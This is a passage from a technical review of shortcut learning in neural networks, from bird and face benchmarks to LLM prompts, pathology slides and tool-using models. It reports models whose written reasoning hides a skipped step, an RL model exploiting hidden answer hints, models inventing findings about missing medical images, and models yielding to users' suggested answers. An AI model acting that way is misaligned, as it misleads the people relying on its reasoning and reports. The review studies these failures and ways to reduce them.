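If the number of examples to memorise decides the outcome, removing ordinary examples should help more than giving the exceptions extra weight. Sagawa and colleagues tested this by subsampling: they randomly discarded pictures until every group was as small as the smallest one, then minimised the ordinary average loss. This leaves 224 of the 4,795 pictures in Waterbirds (56 per group) and 3.4% of the data in CelebA.

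With subsampling, larger networks had lower error both on average and in the worst group.

| CelebA training | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, all data, upweighted | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| Large network, subsampled | 11.1% | 15.1% |
| Large network, all data, ordinary loss | 4.6% | over 50% |

After subsampling, half of the remaining examples are exceptions to the spurious cue, so relying on it no longer leaves the network with fewer examples to memorise. Upweighting and subsampling both give the groups equal weight in the loss, but only subsampling reduces the number of examples the network has to fit.

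As the first column shows, the network trained on all the data made less than half as many errors on average as the one trained on the subsample, because gender does predict hair colour in this collection. Subsampling also requires someone to label the groups in advance, and would leave almost nothing to train on if one group had only a handful of examples.

Strong weight decay also made upweighting effective in large networks. It kept them from fitting every training example, so the extra weight on rare groups had an effect again. Weight decay without upweighting did not help. With both, larger models even seemed to do better than small ones on Waterbirds, but on CelebA a small network still had the lowest worst-group error.

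### Network size under ordinary training

Most engineers do not know the groups, so they cannot upweight them. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) studied this case in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*. They trained several kinds of network at different depths and widths, minimising the ordinary average loss until the networks fitted nearly all of the training data. The tests included Waterbirds, two CelebA tasks and the sentence pairs of MultiNLI.

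Greater size did not increase worst-group error in any of these settings, and sometimes reduced it. On Waterbirds, a ResNet152 pretrained on other images had a worst-group error about 18% lower than a similarly pretrained ResNet18. Larger pretrained language models also did better on MultiNLI. On CelebA, size made little difference even with pretraining. Networks trained from scratch neither improved nor got worse with size on any of the tasks.

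These results are compatible with those of Sagawa and colleagues, who also found no harm from size under ordinary training. Their small networks already did badly without upweighting, so larger ones could not do much worse. When Pham and colleagues repeated the Waterbirds set-up with random combinations of features, worst-group error stayed near 50% above 1,000 combinations.

The improvement on Waterbirds is harder to explain because both studies used pretrained networks there. However, they enlarged different parts. Sagawa and colleagues kept the pretrained network fixed and added random combinations of its features, which gave the classifier more capacity to memorise but no new information about birds. Pham and colleagues enlarged the pretrained network itself, which may have made it better at recognising birds.

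A simple calculation shows why better recognition could matter so much. Suppose that the two kinds of bird are equally common, a network can identify the bird correctly 90% of the time, the background indicates the right kind 95% of the time, and the errors are independent. When the two cues disagree on in-distribution data, the odds are 19 to 9 that the background is right, so even a network that combined the cues perfectly would follow the background. If a better network can identify the bird 98% of the time, the odds become 49 to 19 in favour of the bird, and the best guess follows the bird instead. Neither study tested this explanation, and it does not explain why larger size did not help on CelebA.

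Pham and colleagues advise using larger pretrained models when the groups are unknown. They found that training directly on the worst group's loss generally works better than ordinary training when the groups are known.

### A trade-off between test loss and spurious cues

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove that good in-distribution performance and independence from spurious cues can pull in different directions. Their model predicts a number rather than a class. Each input consists of a core part x and a spurious part y, and the target g depends only on x, apart from random noise. The spurious part is correlated with x, as a blue background is correlated with a boat. They measure how far a trained model f relies on it by exchanging the core part for one from an unrelated example:

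C = Cov( f(x̃, y), g )

If the prediction for a truck on a boat's background still correlates with the boat's label, the background must be responsible. A correlation of zero means that the model does not rely on the spurious part by this measure.

Linear regression with enough data and no penalty on the weights has an expected C of zero. It separates x from y and finds that y adds nothing. With a penalty on squared weights, the result changes. Take one core number and one spurious number, each with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.9 between them, and let the target equal the core number. With unlimited data and a penalty of strength λ, the weights are

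w_core = (1 + λ − 0.81) / ((1 + λ)² − 0.81)

w_spurious = 0.9 · λ / ((1 + λ)² − 0.81)

Without a penalty, the weights on the core and spurious numbers are 1 and 0. With λ = 0.1, they are about 0.73 and 0.23. The penalty applies to squared weights, so two moderate weights are penalized less than one large one. The spurious number is similar enough to the core number to replace part of its contribution, and the prediction loses little accuracy as long as the two stay correlated.

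In this example the penalty only does harm, because the data are noiseless and plentiful. With a finite, noisy sample, some penalty reduces the test loss by keeping the weights from fitting the noise. Bombari and Mondelli show that the penalty with the lowest in-distribution test loss lies in a range where C is positive and increases with the penalty. Their proof assumes Gaussian inputs, uncorrelated core values, and enough examples relative to the number of inputs. An engineer who tunes the penalty on in-distribution test data will therefore get a model that relies to some extent on the spurious part.

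Weight decay helped large upweighted networks by stopping them from memorising exceptions that the weighted loss had made important. The regression model has no upweighted groups, so its result does not contradict that finding.

#### What extra parameters do in this theory

To study large models, Bombari and Mondelli add a layer of p random nonlinear units and train only the weights on top. When p is much larger than the number of examples n, the predictions approach those of plain linear regression with an effective penalty of

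λ_eff = (2d/n) · (μ̃²/μ₁²) + (2d/p) · (λ/μ₁²)

The input has 2d values, λ is the penalty the engineer sets, and μ₁² and μ̃² measure the linear and nonlinear parts of the units' response. The first term remains even when λ is zero, so a very large model of this kind behaves as if it had been trained with a penalty, and relies on spurious cues accordingly.

The researchers tested this with two kinds of unit. With a common nonlinear response, the effective penalty was about 0.05 and the model clearly relied on the spurious part. With a nearly linear response, the penalty was about 0.005 and the model hardly relied on the spurious part. An ordinary two-layer network trained on coloured digits, and on photographs of boats and trucks, also kept relying on spurious cues when the penalty was close to zero.

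The remaining term does not contain p, so once a model is large enough for the theorem to apply, adding parameters does not change the reliance. Pham and colleagues got similarly flat results for networks trained from scratch, but this may be a coincidence, since real networks also learn their features and the units in the theorem are fixed. The term does shrink as n grows, so data matters more than parameters in the theory.

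### How many examples a better rule needs

Marty and colleagues derive the role of data from description length, the number of bits needed to state a model plus the data's remaining errors under it. For N examples and a model p, the expected total is

L(p) + N · E[ −log₂ p(y | x) ]

L(p) is the length of the model, counted once, and the second term is the loss in bits, summed over every example. The theory treats training as a search for the model with the smallest total.

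This example compares three hypothetical models for the same task. A spurious model takes 100 bits to describe and has a loss of 0.2 bits per example. A robust model, which uses only the core cue, takes 1,000 bits and has a loss of 0.05 bits per example. A third model, which uses every available cue, takes 10,000 bits and has no loss. The table gives the total length in bits, with the smallest total in bold.

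| Examples | Spurious model | Robust model | Model that uses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **300** | 1,050 | 10,000 |
| 6,000 | **1,300** | **1,300** | 10,000 |
| 50,000 | 10,100 | **3,500** | 10,000 |
| 180,000 | 36,100 | **10,000** | **10,000** |
| 1,000,000 | 200,100 | 51,000 | **10,000** |

The shortest description changes at 6,000 examples and again at 180,000. Each switch comes where the extra length of the more complicated model equals its total saving in loss:

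N = (difference in model length) / (difference in loss per example)

The first switch happens at 900 / 0.15 = 6,000 examples and the second at 9,000 / 0.05 = 180,000. Below 6,000 examples, the core cue would improve predictions, but not by enough to justify the more complicated rule. Above 180,000, the network replaces the robust model with one that predicts better on the training source but may fail elsewhere. More data is therefore an advantage only until the second switch, after which it becomes a disadvantage.

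The formula also implies that factors other than the amount of data could move the first switch. If the training set contained more exceptions to the spurious cue, so that relying on it added 0.5 bits per example instead of 0.2, the switch would come at 2,000 examples. If the network had already learned most of what the robust model requires, so that the model took only 200 further bits to state, the switch would come at about 670. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining works this way, by supplying part of the structure in advance. They did not test this, but it would fit the better results of large pretrained networks.

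The second switch happens only if the other cues add information that the core cue lacks, as the background does for the 90% bird detector.

#### The test with coloured digits

Marty and colleagues tested the theory with a task in which they could control how predictive and how complicated each cue was. A network had to tell whether a handwritten digit was below five. The digits were red or green, and in some versions the rightmost column of pixels contained one of many random patterns, called watermarks.

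In one version, the digit predicted the label perfectly and the colour matched it 75% of the time. Colour is easy to learn but leaves about 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the label per example. Networks relied on colour when the dataset was small and on the digit when it was large, as in ordinary shortcut learning.

In the other version, the researchers flipped the labels of 15% of the digits. Red meant "five or more" in half of the examples and "below five" in the other half, and the watermark determined which meaning applied. Colour and watermark together predicted every label, including the flipped ones, but neither helped alone, as with the two bits of a parity problem. To use them, a network had to learn 100 different watermarks. Networks relied most on the digit when trained on medium-sized datasets, and with more data they shifted to the watermarks. The watermarks would be useless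 on images with new watermark patterns, so the medium-sized datasets were best for robustness.

To predict the switches, the researchers needed a length in bits for each model. They trained networks on data in which only one cue was informative and recorded how much worse each network predicted the next examples while it was still learning:

L(p) ≈ Σᵢ [ log₂ p_N(yᵢ | xᵢ) − log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ | xᵢ) ]

Here pᵢ is the network trained on the examples before the i-th, and p_N is the final network. By this measure, a model is simple if a network needs few examples to learn it. Across versions of the task that varied in noise and number of watermarks, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

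This is strong agreement, but the prediction is not fully independent of the result, because the description lengths come from the learning curves of the same kind of network whose choice they are supposed to predict. The test shows that how fast a network learns each cue separately, together with how well each cue predicts, is enough to tell which cue it will use when both are present. This connects description length with availability, but it does not show that networks compress their data in any deeper sense.

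The networks also switched gradually, using both cues around each switching point, whereas the theory considers only models that use one set of cues or the other. All the results come from a small network with two hidden layers and images of 32 by 32 pixels, because the method requires training a new network for each of many dataset sizes. Marty and colleagues expect models on real tasks, where many cues are partly predictive, to mix cues instead of switching cleanly between them.

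### Larger language models and shortcuts in the prompt

A language model can pick up a shortcut without any change to its parameters. With in-context learning, a user puts a few solved examples into the prompt and the model continues the pattern. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) planted shortcuts in these prompts. For example, in a prompt with four labelled reviews, they added the sentence "This is a shortcut." to the reviews with one label, then added it to test reviews with the other label. A model that relied on the planted sentence instead of the rest of the review would give the wrong label.

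They report that larger models lost more accuracy. The table shows their results for Meta's OPT models, averaged over three datasets of reviews and one of offensive posts.

| Model | Accuracy without shortcut | Loss from a planted word, in points | Loss from a planted sentence, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 84.1% | 8.8 | 29.6 |
| OPT, 2.7 billion | 82.7% | 5.4 | 30.9 |
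| OPT, 6.7 billion | 86.8% | 9.4 | 29.5 |
| OPT, 13 billion | 90.0% | 18.9 | 32.9 |

The averages support a weaker claim. With the planted word, only the largest model differed clearly from the others. With the planted sentence, accuracy fell by almost the same amount at every size, and on one of the review collections it fell least for the largest model. The largest model also had higher accuracy to begin with, so it was still right more often than the smallest model with the planted sentence.

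The comparison between two sizes of GPT-2, an older family of OpenAI models, shows a larger difference but is weaker evidence. On one set of film reviews, a planted word lowered the larger model's accuracy from 63% to 12%, while the smaller model stayed at 50%. But the smaller model was already guessing without the planted word, so its unchanged accuracy doesn't show that it resisted the shortcut.

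Controls make it fairly clear that the shortcut itself caused the losses. The planted text changed accuracy by only a few points when it appeared only in the prompt or only in the test reviews. In prompts with eight examples, planting it in one example lowered accuracy more than planting it in half of them. As with the pictures of stars and moons, however, the examples fit more than one rule, so following the planted text is not obviously a mistake.

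The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists several studies in which larger models were no better than smaller ones at avoiding shortcuts, or were worse. It takes a possible explanation from Jane Pan and colleagues, who found that larger models, unlike smaller ones, can learn new links between inputs and labels from the examples in a prompt. The same ability would make larger models quicker to learn a shortcut planted in those examples.

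#### Word overlap and step-by-step reasoning

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested shortcuts that models had learned in training. It used sentence pairs in which the second sentence repeats words from the first but does not follow from it. For example, "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer" does not imply "The actor encouraged the lawyer". A model that treats matching words as evidence of implication will wrongly answer that the second sentence follows.

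The researchers tested three sizes of LLaMA2-Chat, Meta's family of chat models, with four kinds of prompt. The table averages accuracy over three types of overlap, counting only the pairs in which the second sentence does not follow from the first. Guessing between "follows" and "does not follow" would give 50%.

| Prompt | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 37% | 16% | 43% |
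| With three solved examples | 56% | 24% | 3% |
| Question only, reasoning step by step | 41% | 58% | 47% |
| With solved examples, reasoning step by step | 38% | 40% | 53% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts unless they reason step by step, and the second row strongly supports this. With solved examples, the largest model answered that the second sentence followed from the first for almost all of these pairs, although that was wrong for 97% of them. Its accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs was 57.8%, compared with about 33% for a constant answer, so it was not simply giving the same answer to everything.

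The first row doesn't support the conclusion, since the largest model did best there and the middle one worst. The smallest model's good score in the second row may not mean it resisted the shortcut, because a model has to be able to use a shortcut before it can be misled by one. When the second sentence did follow, that model was right only 59% of the time, so it was mostly guessing on both kinds of pair.

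When the models had to write out their reasoning and were given solved examples, accuracy now rose with size, and the largest model improved from 3% to 53%. Without examples, the middle-sized model did best. Reasoning removed much of the disadvantage of size, but even the highest of these averages was only slightly better than guessing. Results also varied by type of overlap. When the second sentence was a complete clause of the first, as in "Unless the president saw the professor, the student waited", the largest model scored 25% with reasoning and no examples, compared with 35% without reasoning.

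GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, classified 74–100% of the misleading pairs correctly without examples or written reasoning. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, and its training differed from LLaMA2's in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of scale. The result shows that a more capable model doesn't necessarily rely more on word overlap.

#### Shortcuts learned by newer training methods

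The models in these comparisons date from 2019 to 2023, and the trend within one model family may not hold for later models with different training. Experiments from 2026 show that shortcuts also arise when models learn to reason or use tools, but these experiments provide more evidence about the effects of training than about those of size.

Written reasoning helps only if the answer depends on it. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) examines this with models trained on artificial arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at 38. The models had to calculate (a − b) × c by first writing the difference and then the product. For some values of c, a model can often guess the answer without the difference; if c is 0, for example, the answer is always 0. Throughout training, the models relied more on skipping the intermediate step when c had such a value, so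 a model can still use a shortcut when its written reasoning appears to avoid it.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and is rewarded for good ones, can strengthen shortcuts in the same way as training on labels. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters this way on difficult mathematics problems that contained hidden hints to the answer. The model's reward rose quickly during training, but it failed when the hints were missing or misleading. The rising reward did not reveal that the model relied on the hints, just as average accuracy did not reveal the shortcut in Waterbirds.

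*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports that a model learned only one of two similar shortcuts. The model was trained to answer factual questions with a search tool and mathematics problems with a programming tool. When the researchers added an invented web tag to some of the factual questions in training, the model later made unnecessary searches on mathematics problems that contained the tag. The rate of these searches rose by 19.9 points on one test set and 39.2 on another. When the researchers instead added code-like tags to the mathematics problems, the tags had almost no effect on factual questions, although both shortcuts were equally common in training. The model's accuracy had improved steadily on the factual questions during training but had barely changed on the mathematics problems. The difference may arise because a model learns a spurious cue mainly while it is still learning the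 task in which the cue appears.

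## What fails when conditions change, and what helps?

The model that made needless web searches on some of the mathematics problems with an invented tag often still solved them. Other shortcuts lead to wrong answers as soon as conditions change. The number of wrong answers depends on how often the cue no longer predicts the right answer, and on whether the network has learned another cue that still works.

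### Predicting cancer biomarkers from tissue slides

Pathologists stain thin slices of a tumour with two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin, and examine them under a microscope. To choose a treatment, doctors often also need to know the tumour's biomarkers, such as whether a particular gene is mutated, and identifying these requires a separate molecular test. Research groups have therefore trained networks to predict biomarkers from images of the stained slices. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* (2026) describes a study in which Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and colleagues tested such networks on more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers.

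On some tasks, the networks reached just over 80% accuracy. Tumour grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the cells look, reached about 75% on its own. A hospital that already has the grade therefore gains only about five percentage points from the network.

A network can also score well on one biomarker by detecting another that often occurs with it. For example, mutations in the BRAF gene often occur in tumours with microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in short repeated stretches of DNA. A network trained on BRAF labels can therefore score well by recognising the tissue changes that go with MSI.

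A hypothetical example shows how well this can work. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 tumours have MSI, and that BRAF mutations occur in half of those 200 and in 5% of the other 800. A network that recognises MSI perfectly but cannot detect BRAF mutations would rank a random mutated tumour above a random unmutated one 80% of the time, counting ties as half. If the comparison were restricted to tumours with MSI, or to tumours without it, the figure would be 50%, which is no better than guessing.

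When the researchers ran this kind of test on real samples, accuracy fell substantially if they looked only at high-grade breast cancers or only at tumours with MSI. The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026) adds that networks trained to predict MSI in colorectal cancer did worse when the researchers separated the cases by other linked molecular features. Separating patients by the total number of mutations in the tumour had a similar effect.

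Such a fall is good evidence that a network used the linked property, although small subgroups make any single figure uncertain. The network will still be right about as often overall where the same biomarkers occur together in the same proportions. But it will systematically misclassify tumours that have MSI but no BRAF mutation, which an average over all patients does not show. The researchers consider the networks useful for screening and for deciding which cases to examine first, but not as a replacement for molecular tests.

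Hospitals differ in their mix of patients and in how they prepare and scan tissue. The review *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) lists differences in staining, scanners, image compression and slice thickness. It cites work by Jang and colleagues in which networks trained on TCGA, a large public archive of tumour data, predicted mutations less accurately on cases from elsewhere. Some drops of this kind may have causes other than shortcuts. One laboratory may determine MSI with a DNA test and another by staining for certain proteins, and the two methods sometimes disagree about the same tumour. A network trained on labels from one method can then score lower when it is tested against labels from the other.

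### Texture and shape

In an influential 2018 study, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested whether image networks recognise objects by texture or by shape. They used neural style transfer to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, for example a boat with the texture of a chair. Convolutional networks favoured the object that supplied the texture, while people favoured the one that supplied the shape. A network that depends on texture should fail when fog, dusk or an unusual material changes how an object's surface looks but leaves its outline intact.

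*Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, also from 2018, reached the narrower conclusion that texture was about as strong a cue as shape, and that networks responded to short pieces of outline but not to how the pieces fit together. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* (2023) describes some of the tests, in which the networks classified a teapot with the texture of a golf ball by its texture. They did poorly on silhouettes of animals and on glass ornaments that people recognised easily, and they could not classify plain outlines at all.

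Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the claim about texture and object to the style-transfer test on several grounds:

- The borrowed texture also contained colours and pieces of outline, so a network could follow it without preferring texture as such.
- The texture covered the whole picture, including the background, while the shape was in only one place. A network that adds up evidence from every position therefore receives much more of the texture.
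- People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

They also argue that testing a network on pictures where two cues conflict shows only which cue the network follows, not how much its accuracy on ordinary pictures depends on each.

In their own test, the researchers removed one cue at a time. They used 800 photographs from 16 categories and showed each one to 20 people for a fifth of a second. They disturbed the overall shape by cutting each picture into nine squares and shuffling them, and used 36 squares to disturb local shape as well. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but largely keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. The table shows the percentage of the original accuracy that remained.

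| Viewer | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the networks rely mainly on local shape. However, the manipulations differ in strength, which makes the columns harder to compare. On a separate set of pictures, the researchers found that the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling 36 squares left less than a fifth of the shape. A stronger texture filter might have lowered accuracy further, but it would also have damaged the shapes. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between squares, which might themselves lower accuracy.

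Comparisons within a column are safer, and they show that training matters a great deal. The two ResNet50s in the table have the same architecture, but the one with modern training kept more than twice as much of its accuracy when the squares were small. This counts against the argument in Kayyam (2026), *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, that the weakness comes from the network's architecture and that purely feed-forward convolutional networks will stay biased towards texture whatever data they learn from. Architecture may still matter, since another convolutional network, EfficientNet, kept only 24% of its accuracy despite a modern training procedure.

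Two studies from 2026 suggest that networks still fall short of people at recognising shapes. According to *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, a report by the news agency dpa, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues compared people with more than 200 networks on manipulated versions of 240 pictures. No network matched the human pattern across all conditions, and people did better when only a silhouette was available. In a follow-up experiment, they filled outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still recognised the animals and objects, but most networks failed and classified cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window grilles or chain mail. Networks trained on both pictures and text were closer to people overall, but lost this advantage when the task depended on the overall shape.

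*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) again used pictures in which shape and texture conflicted. Five of the best networks classified the object by its shape in 35% of trials and by its texture in 27%. People reached 87% for shape and 56% for texture, but their task was easier because the researchers told them which of the two to name. The networks' preference for shape was weaker than people's.

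The papers' results are more consistent than their titles suggest. Networks rely heavily on small-scale structure and make poor use of outlines alone. Researchers disagree mainly about whether to call that structure texture or local shape, and the extent to which better training can reduce this reliance.

Whether texture is a spurious cue also depends on the task. Burgert and colleagues found that ResNet50s trained on aerial photographs depended more on texture than those trained on pictures of everyday objects, and those trained on medical pictures depended more on colour. Fields and residential areas look like textures from above, and colour helps to diagnose some diseases. In these tasks, forcing a network to rely on shape could remove a core cue.

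### Medical questions without the picture

Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings* describes a March 2026 preprint in which Mohammad Asadi and colleagues asked 12 models questions about pictures, such as which type of tissue a slide showed, but left the picture out in some trials. Sometimes a model reported that the picture was missing, but usually it described a nonexistent one and answered the question. Every model did this to some extent in all 20 fields the researchers tested, and the effect was particularly strong in medicine. Without a picture, the answers also leaned towards diagnoses that call for urgent follow-up.

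The models did well on standard tests of picture understanding even when they received no pictures. The wording of a question can hint at the answer, and some models may have encountered the test material during training. A model's score on such a test should therefore be compared with its score without the pictures, just as a pathology network's score should be compared with predictions based on tumour grade. If a model scored 70% with the pictures and 60% without them, the pictures would have added only ten points.

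A model that answers without a picture may still use one when it is available. To test this, an experimenter would keep the question and swap the picture for one that requires a different answer. Asadi says that the models are very good at interpreting images. Answering without a picture is still a problem in practice, because if a few files in a large batch are missing or damaged, the model may return a detailed and convincing report on each of them.

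### How reliable must a misleading tag be?

In language models that use tools, shortcuts depend on how reliably a cue predicts the tool. In *Spurious Tool Use*, researchers trained a model on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. They tested several cues, including an instruction to put the final answer between special tags. They varied the share of questions with this instruction that called for a search, then measured how much more often the model searched when a mathematics problem included the instruction.

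| Questions with the instruction that call for a search | Extra searches, difficult mathematics | Extra searches, school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The effect seems to vanish between 80% and 70%, though the exact threshold is uncertain because the researchers trained only one model per condition. The model learned the shortcut even though the instruction added almost no information about which tool to use, since anyone can tell a factual question from a mathematics problem by reading it. As with the bright pixel on the handwritten digits, the model probably used the cue more because it was easy to extract than because it improved predictions.

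The meaning of the cue mattered too. The web tag increased searches by up to 39.2 points, but code-like tags on the same factual questions increased them by at most 3.5 points. On mathematics problems, tags that suggested searching had no meaningful effect on the use of the programming tool. To learn such a shortcut, a model may therefore need both steady progress on the task and a cue that already suggests the tool.

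Tests that score only the final answer can miss a model's dependence on a cue. On the difficult problems, the model trained with the web tag searched in 22.6% of cases with the tag and 2.7% without it, but its accuracy was almost the same, at 53.4% and 54.0%. The answer-tag instruction did lower accuracy, from 93.4% to 81.6% on school mathematics.

### When it is better to use every cue

Ignoring a cue loses the accuracy it supplies for as long as it stays reliable. This is a drawback of networks that use only the core cue, or only properties that cause the label, even though these cases seem to favour them. Limiting a network to causes would also rule out many core cues, because slides and photographs mostly contain effects of the label. For example, a mutation changes the tissue, and a bird's species determines its shape.

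How much reliability can a cue lose before it does more harm than good? Suppose that the label y is +1 or −1 and that a network receives two noisy cues:

z₁ = y + noise, z₂ = y · μ + noise

The noise in each cue is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors are unrelated. The first is the core cue, and μ is the strength of the second. The best rule for the training data is to add z₁ and μ · z₂ and take the sign of the sum. If the strength of the second cue changes to μ′ in new conditions, the accuracy of this rule is

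Φ( (1 + μ · μ′) / √(1 + μ²) )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below x. The core cue alone is right Φ(1) = 84.1% of the time. The table gives the accuracy of the rule that uses both cues.

| Second cue in new conditions | Weak cue (μ = 0.5) | Equally strong cue (μ = 1) | Strong cue (μ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 86.8% | 92.1% | 98.7% |
| Half as strong | 84.3% | 85.6% | 91.0% |
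| Useless | 81.4% | 76.0% | 67.3% |
| Reversed | 74.9% | 50.0% | 9.0% |

Using both cues beats the core cue alone whenever

μ′/μ > (√(1 + μ²) − 1) / μ²

The right-hand side is always below one half. So if the second cue keeps at least half of its strength, a network does better in the new conditions by using the cue than by ignoring it, even at the old weight.

The core cue can also weaken. If fog halves its strength but doesn't affect a second cue that was equally strong, the rule that uses both cues is right 85.6% of the time, while the rule that uses only the core cue is right 69.1% of the time. Relying on several cues protects against the loss of any one when nobody knows which will fail.

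The argument for using every cue is therefore strongest when changes are moderate and the cues fail independently. It fails when one strong cue can vanish or reverse, as the background does for a duck in a wood. It also assumes that the network weights its cues optimally for the training data, but Hermann and colleagues found that networks give too much weight to cues that are easy to extract. A real network could therefore lose more accuracy than the table indicates. The calculation also covers only average accuracy, and a cue that helps with most other patients doesn't help with a patient whose tumour has MSI but no BRAF mutation.

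### Training for the worst group

If engineers know which groups a shortcut harms, they can include them in the objective. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group currently does worst:

θ̂ = arg min over θ of max over g of (average loss on group g)

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the Waterbirds pictures to test this method. A rule that uses only the background misclassifies 5% of the training pictures, so ordinary training would select it over a bird detector that is wrong 10% of the time in every group. But the background rule is wrong on every picture in two of the groups, so its worst-group error is 100%. Group DRO would select the bird detector, whose worst-group error is 10%. This choice would double the average error on pictures like those in the training set, from 5% to 10%.

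This objective can fail in large networks for the same reason that upweighting does. Once a network fits every training example, even the largest group loss is near zero, and the objective no longer distinguishes the bird detector from the shortcut. Group DRO therefore also needs regularization such as strong weight decay. In the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues, group DRO reached 91.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Subsampling and retraining the last layer use the same group labels and require less computation.

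Relying on group labels is a serious drawback in medicine because the groups can be very small. The Warwick study covered 8,221 patients and four cancers, an average of about 2,055 patients per cancer. Dividing one cancer's patients by the biomarker to be predicted and four linked properties, each present or absent, would give 32 groups averaging 64 patients each. Because many biomarkers tend to occur together or exclude one another, some groups would be far smaller or empty, and training for the worst group would then depend on a handful of patients.

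### Looking for cues that work everywhere

Another family of methods needs no labels for the spurious cue, only data from several sources. These methods look for rules that hold in all of them. In invariant risk minimisation, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, training adds a penalty for each source e:

penalty for source e = ( d/dw of the average loss on source e, at w = 1 )²

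Here w multiplies all the scores the network gives. If scaling the scores slightly up or down would reduce the loss on some source, the network is overconfident or underconfident on that source, and the penalty is positive.

Consider two collections of bird pictures, one in which the background predicts the bird 95% of the time and another in which it does so 80% of the time. A network that uses only the background gives its answer a score of m, which corresponds to a confidence of p. If the background is right with probability a, the derivative is

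m · (p − a)

The penalty is zero only if the confidence matches the reliability of the background, or if the score is zero. The matching confidence is 95% in the first collection and 80% in the second, so no single confidence works for both. To avoid the penalty, the network has to stop using the background. If the bird's shape is right 90% of the time in both collections, a confidence of 90% avoids the penalty.

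The same formula shows when the method fails. If the background is right 95% of the time in both collections, the penalty does not distinguish it from a core cue. If one collection has blurred pictures, the shape of the bird becomes less reliable there, and the network is penalised for using shape even though it is the core cue. Once a network has memorised the training pictures with near certainty, every derivative is close to zero whatever rule the network follows, so a penalty on the training data stops working for the same reason that group DRO does.

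The colorectal cancer review describes a related method for tissue slides, by Bustos and colleagues, that discourages a network from keeping information about a sample's origin, such as the research project or the glass slide. This can help if those details are spurious. But if one project enrolled more patients with advanced cancer, removing every trace of the project would also remove some information about the disease.

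### Changing the last stage of training

Developers can also change the last stage of language model training, when a model already trained on a large body of text learns to follow instructions. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compares three methods for this stage. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers, one better than the other, and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses single answers marked good or bad.

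The researchers built artificial tasks in which a spurious correlation affected either 10% or 90% of the data. Models often, but not always, performed worse when the correlation affected more of the data. The two preference-based methods could be more robust in mathematical reasoning, while supervised fine-tuning was more robust in complex, long-context tasks. No method was best in every case, so switching methods is not a general remedy.

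A more specific remedy is to make the reward depend on the decision that the shortcut affects. In *Spurious Tool Use*, the model originally earned a reward of 1 for a right answer, with no penalty for unnecessary searches. The researchers then had a second language model judge whether each tool use was necessary, and subtracted 0.5 for each one that wasn't. The extra searches caused by the tags fell to almost zero, and accuracy on the mathematics problems stayed about the same or improved. But these problems never require a search, so the results do not show whether the penalty also discouraged useful searches. The remedy also works only if someone knows which decision to check and the same cue does not affect the judge's verdicts.

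### Consistency training

Language models often change their answer when the user adds a suggestion such as "I believe the answer is B". Consistency training teaches a model to answer the same way with and without the suggestion. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) tested four versions of this training on two open models, Google's Gemma with 2 billion parameters and Meta's Llama with 8 billion. One version trains the model's written answers to match, another its internal activations, and a third its attention, which determines how strongly the model draws on each part of the text. The fourth uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose the suggested answer about equally often with and without the suggestion.

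With all four versions, wrong suggestions changed right answers less often. On Gemma, the version based on written answers and the one based on reinforcement learning each removed at least three quarters of these changes, and the other two each removed about half. On Llama, reinforcement learning removed nearly all of them. The effect was weaker for kinds of misleading text that had not appeared in training, such as a planted earlier answer.

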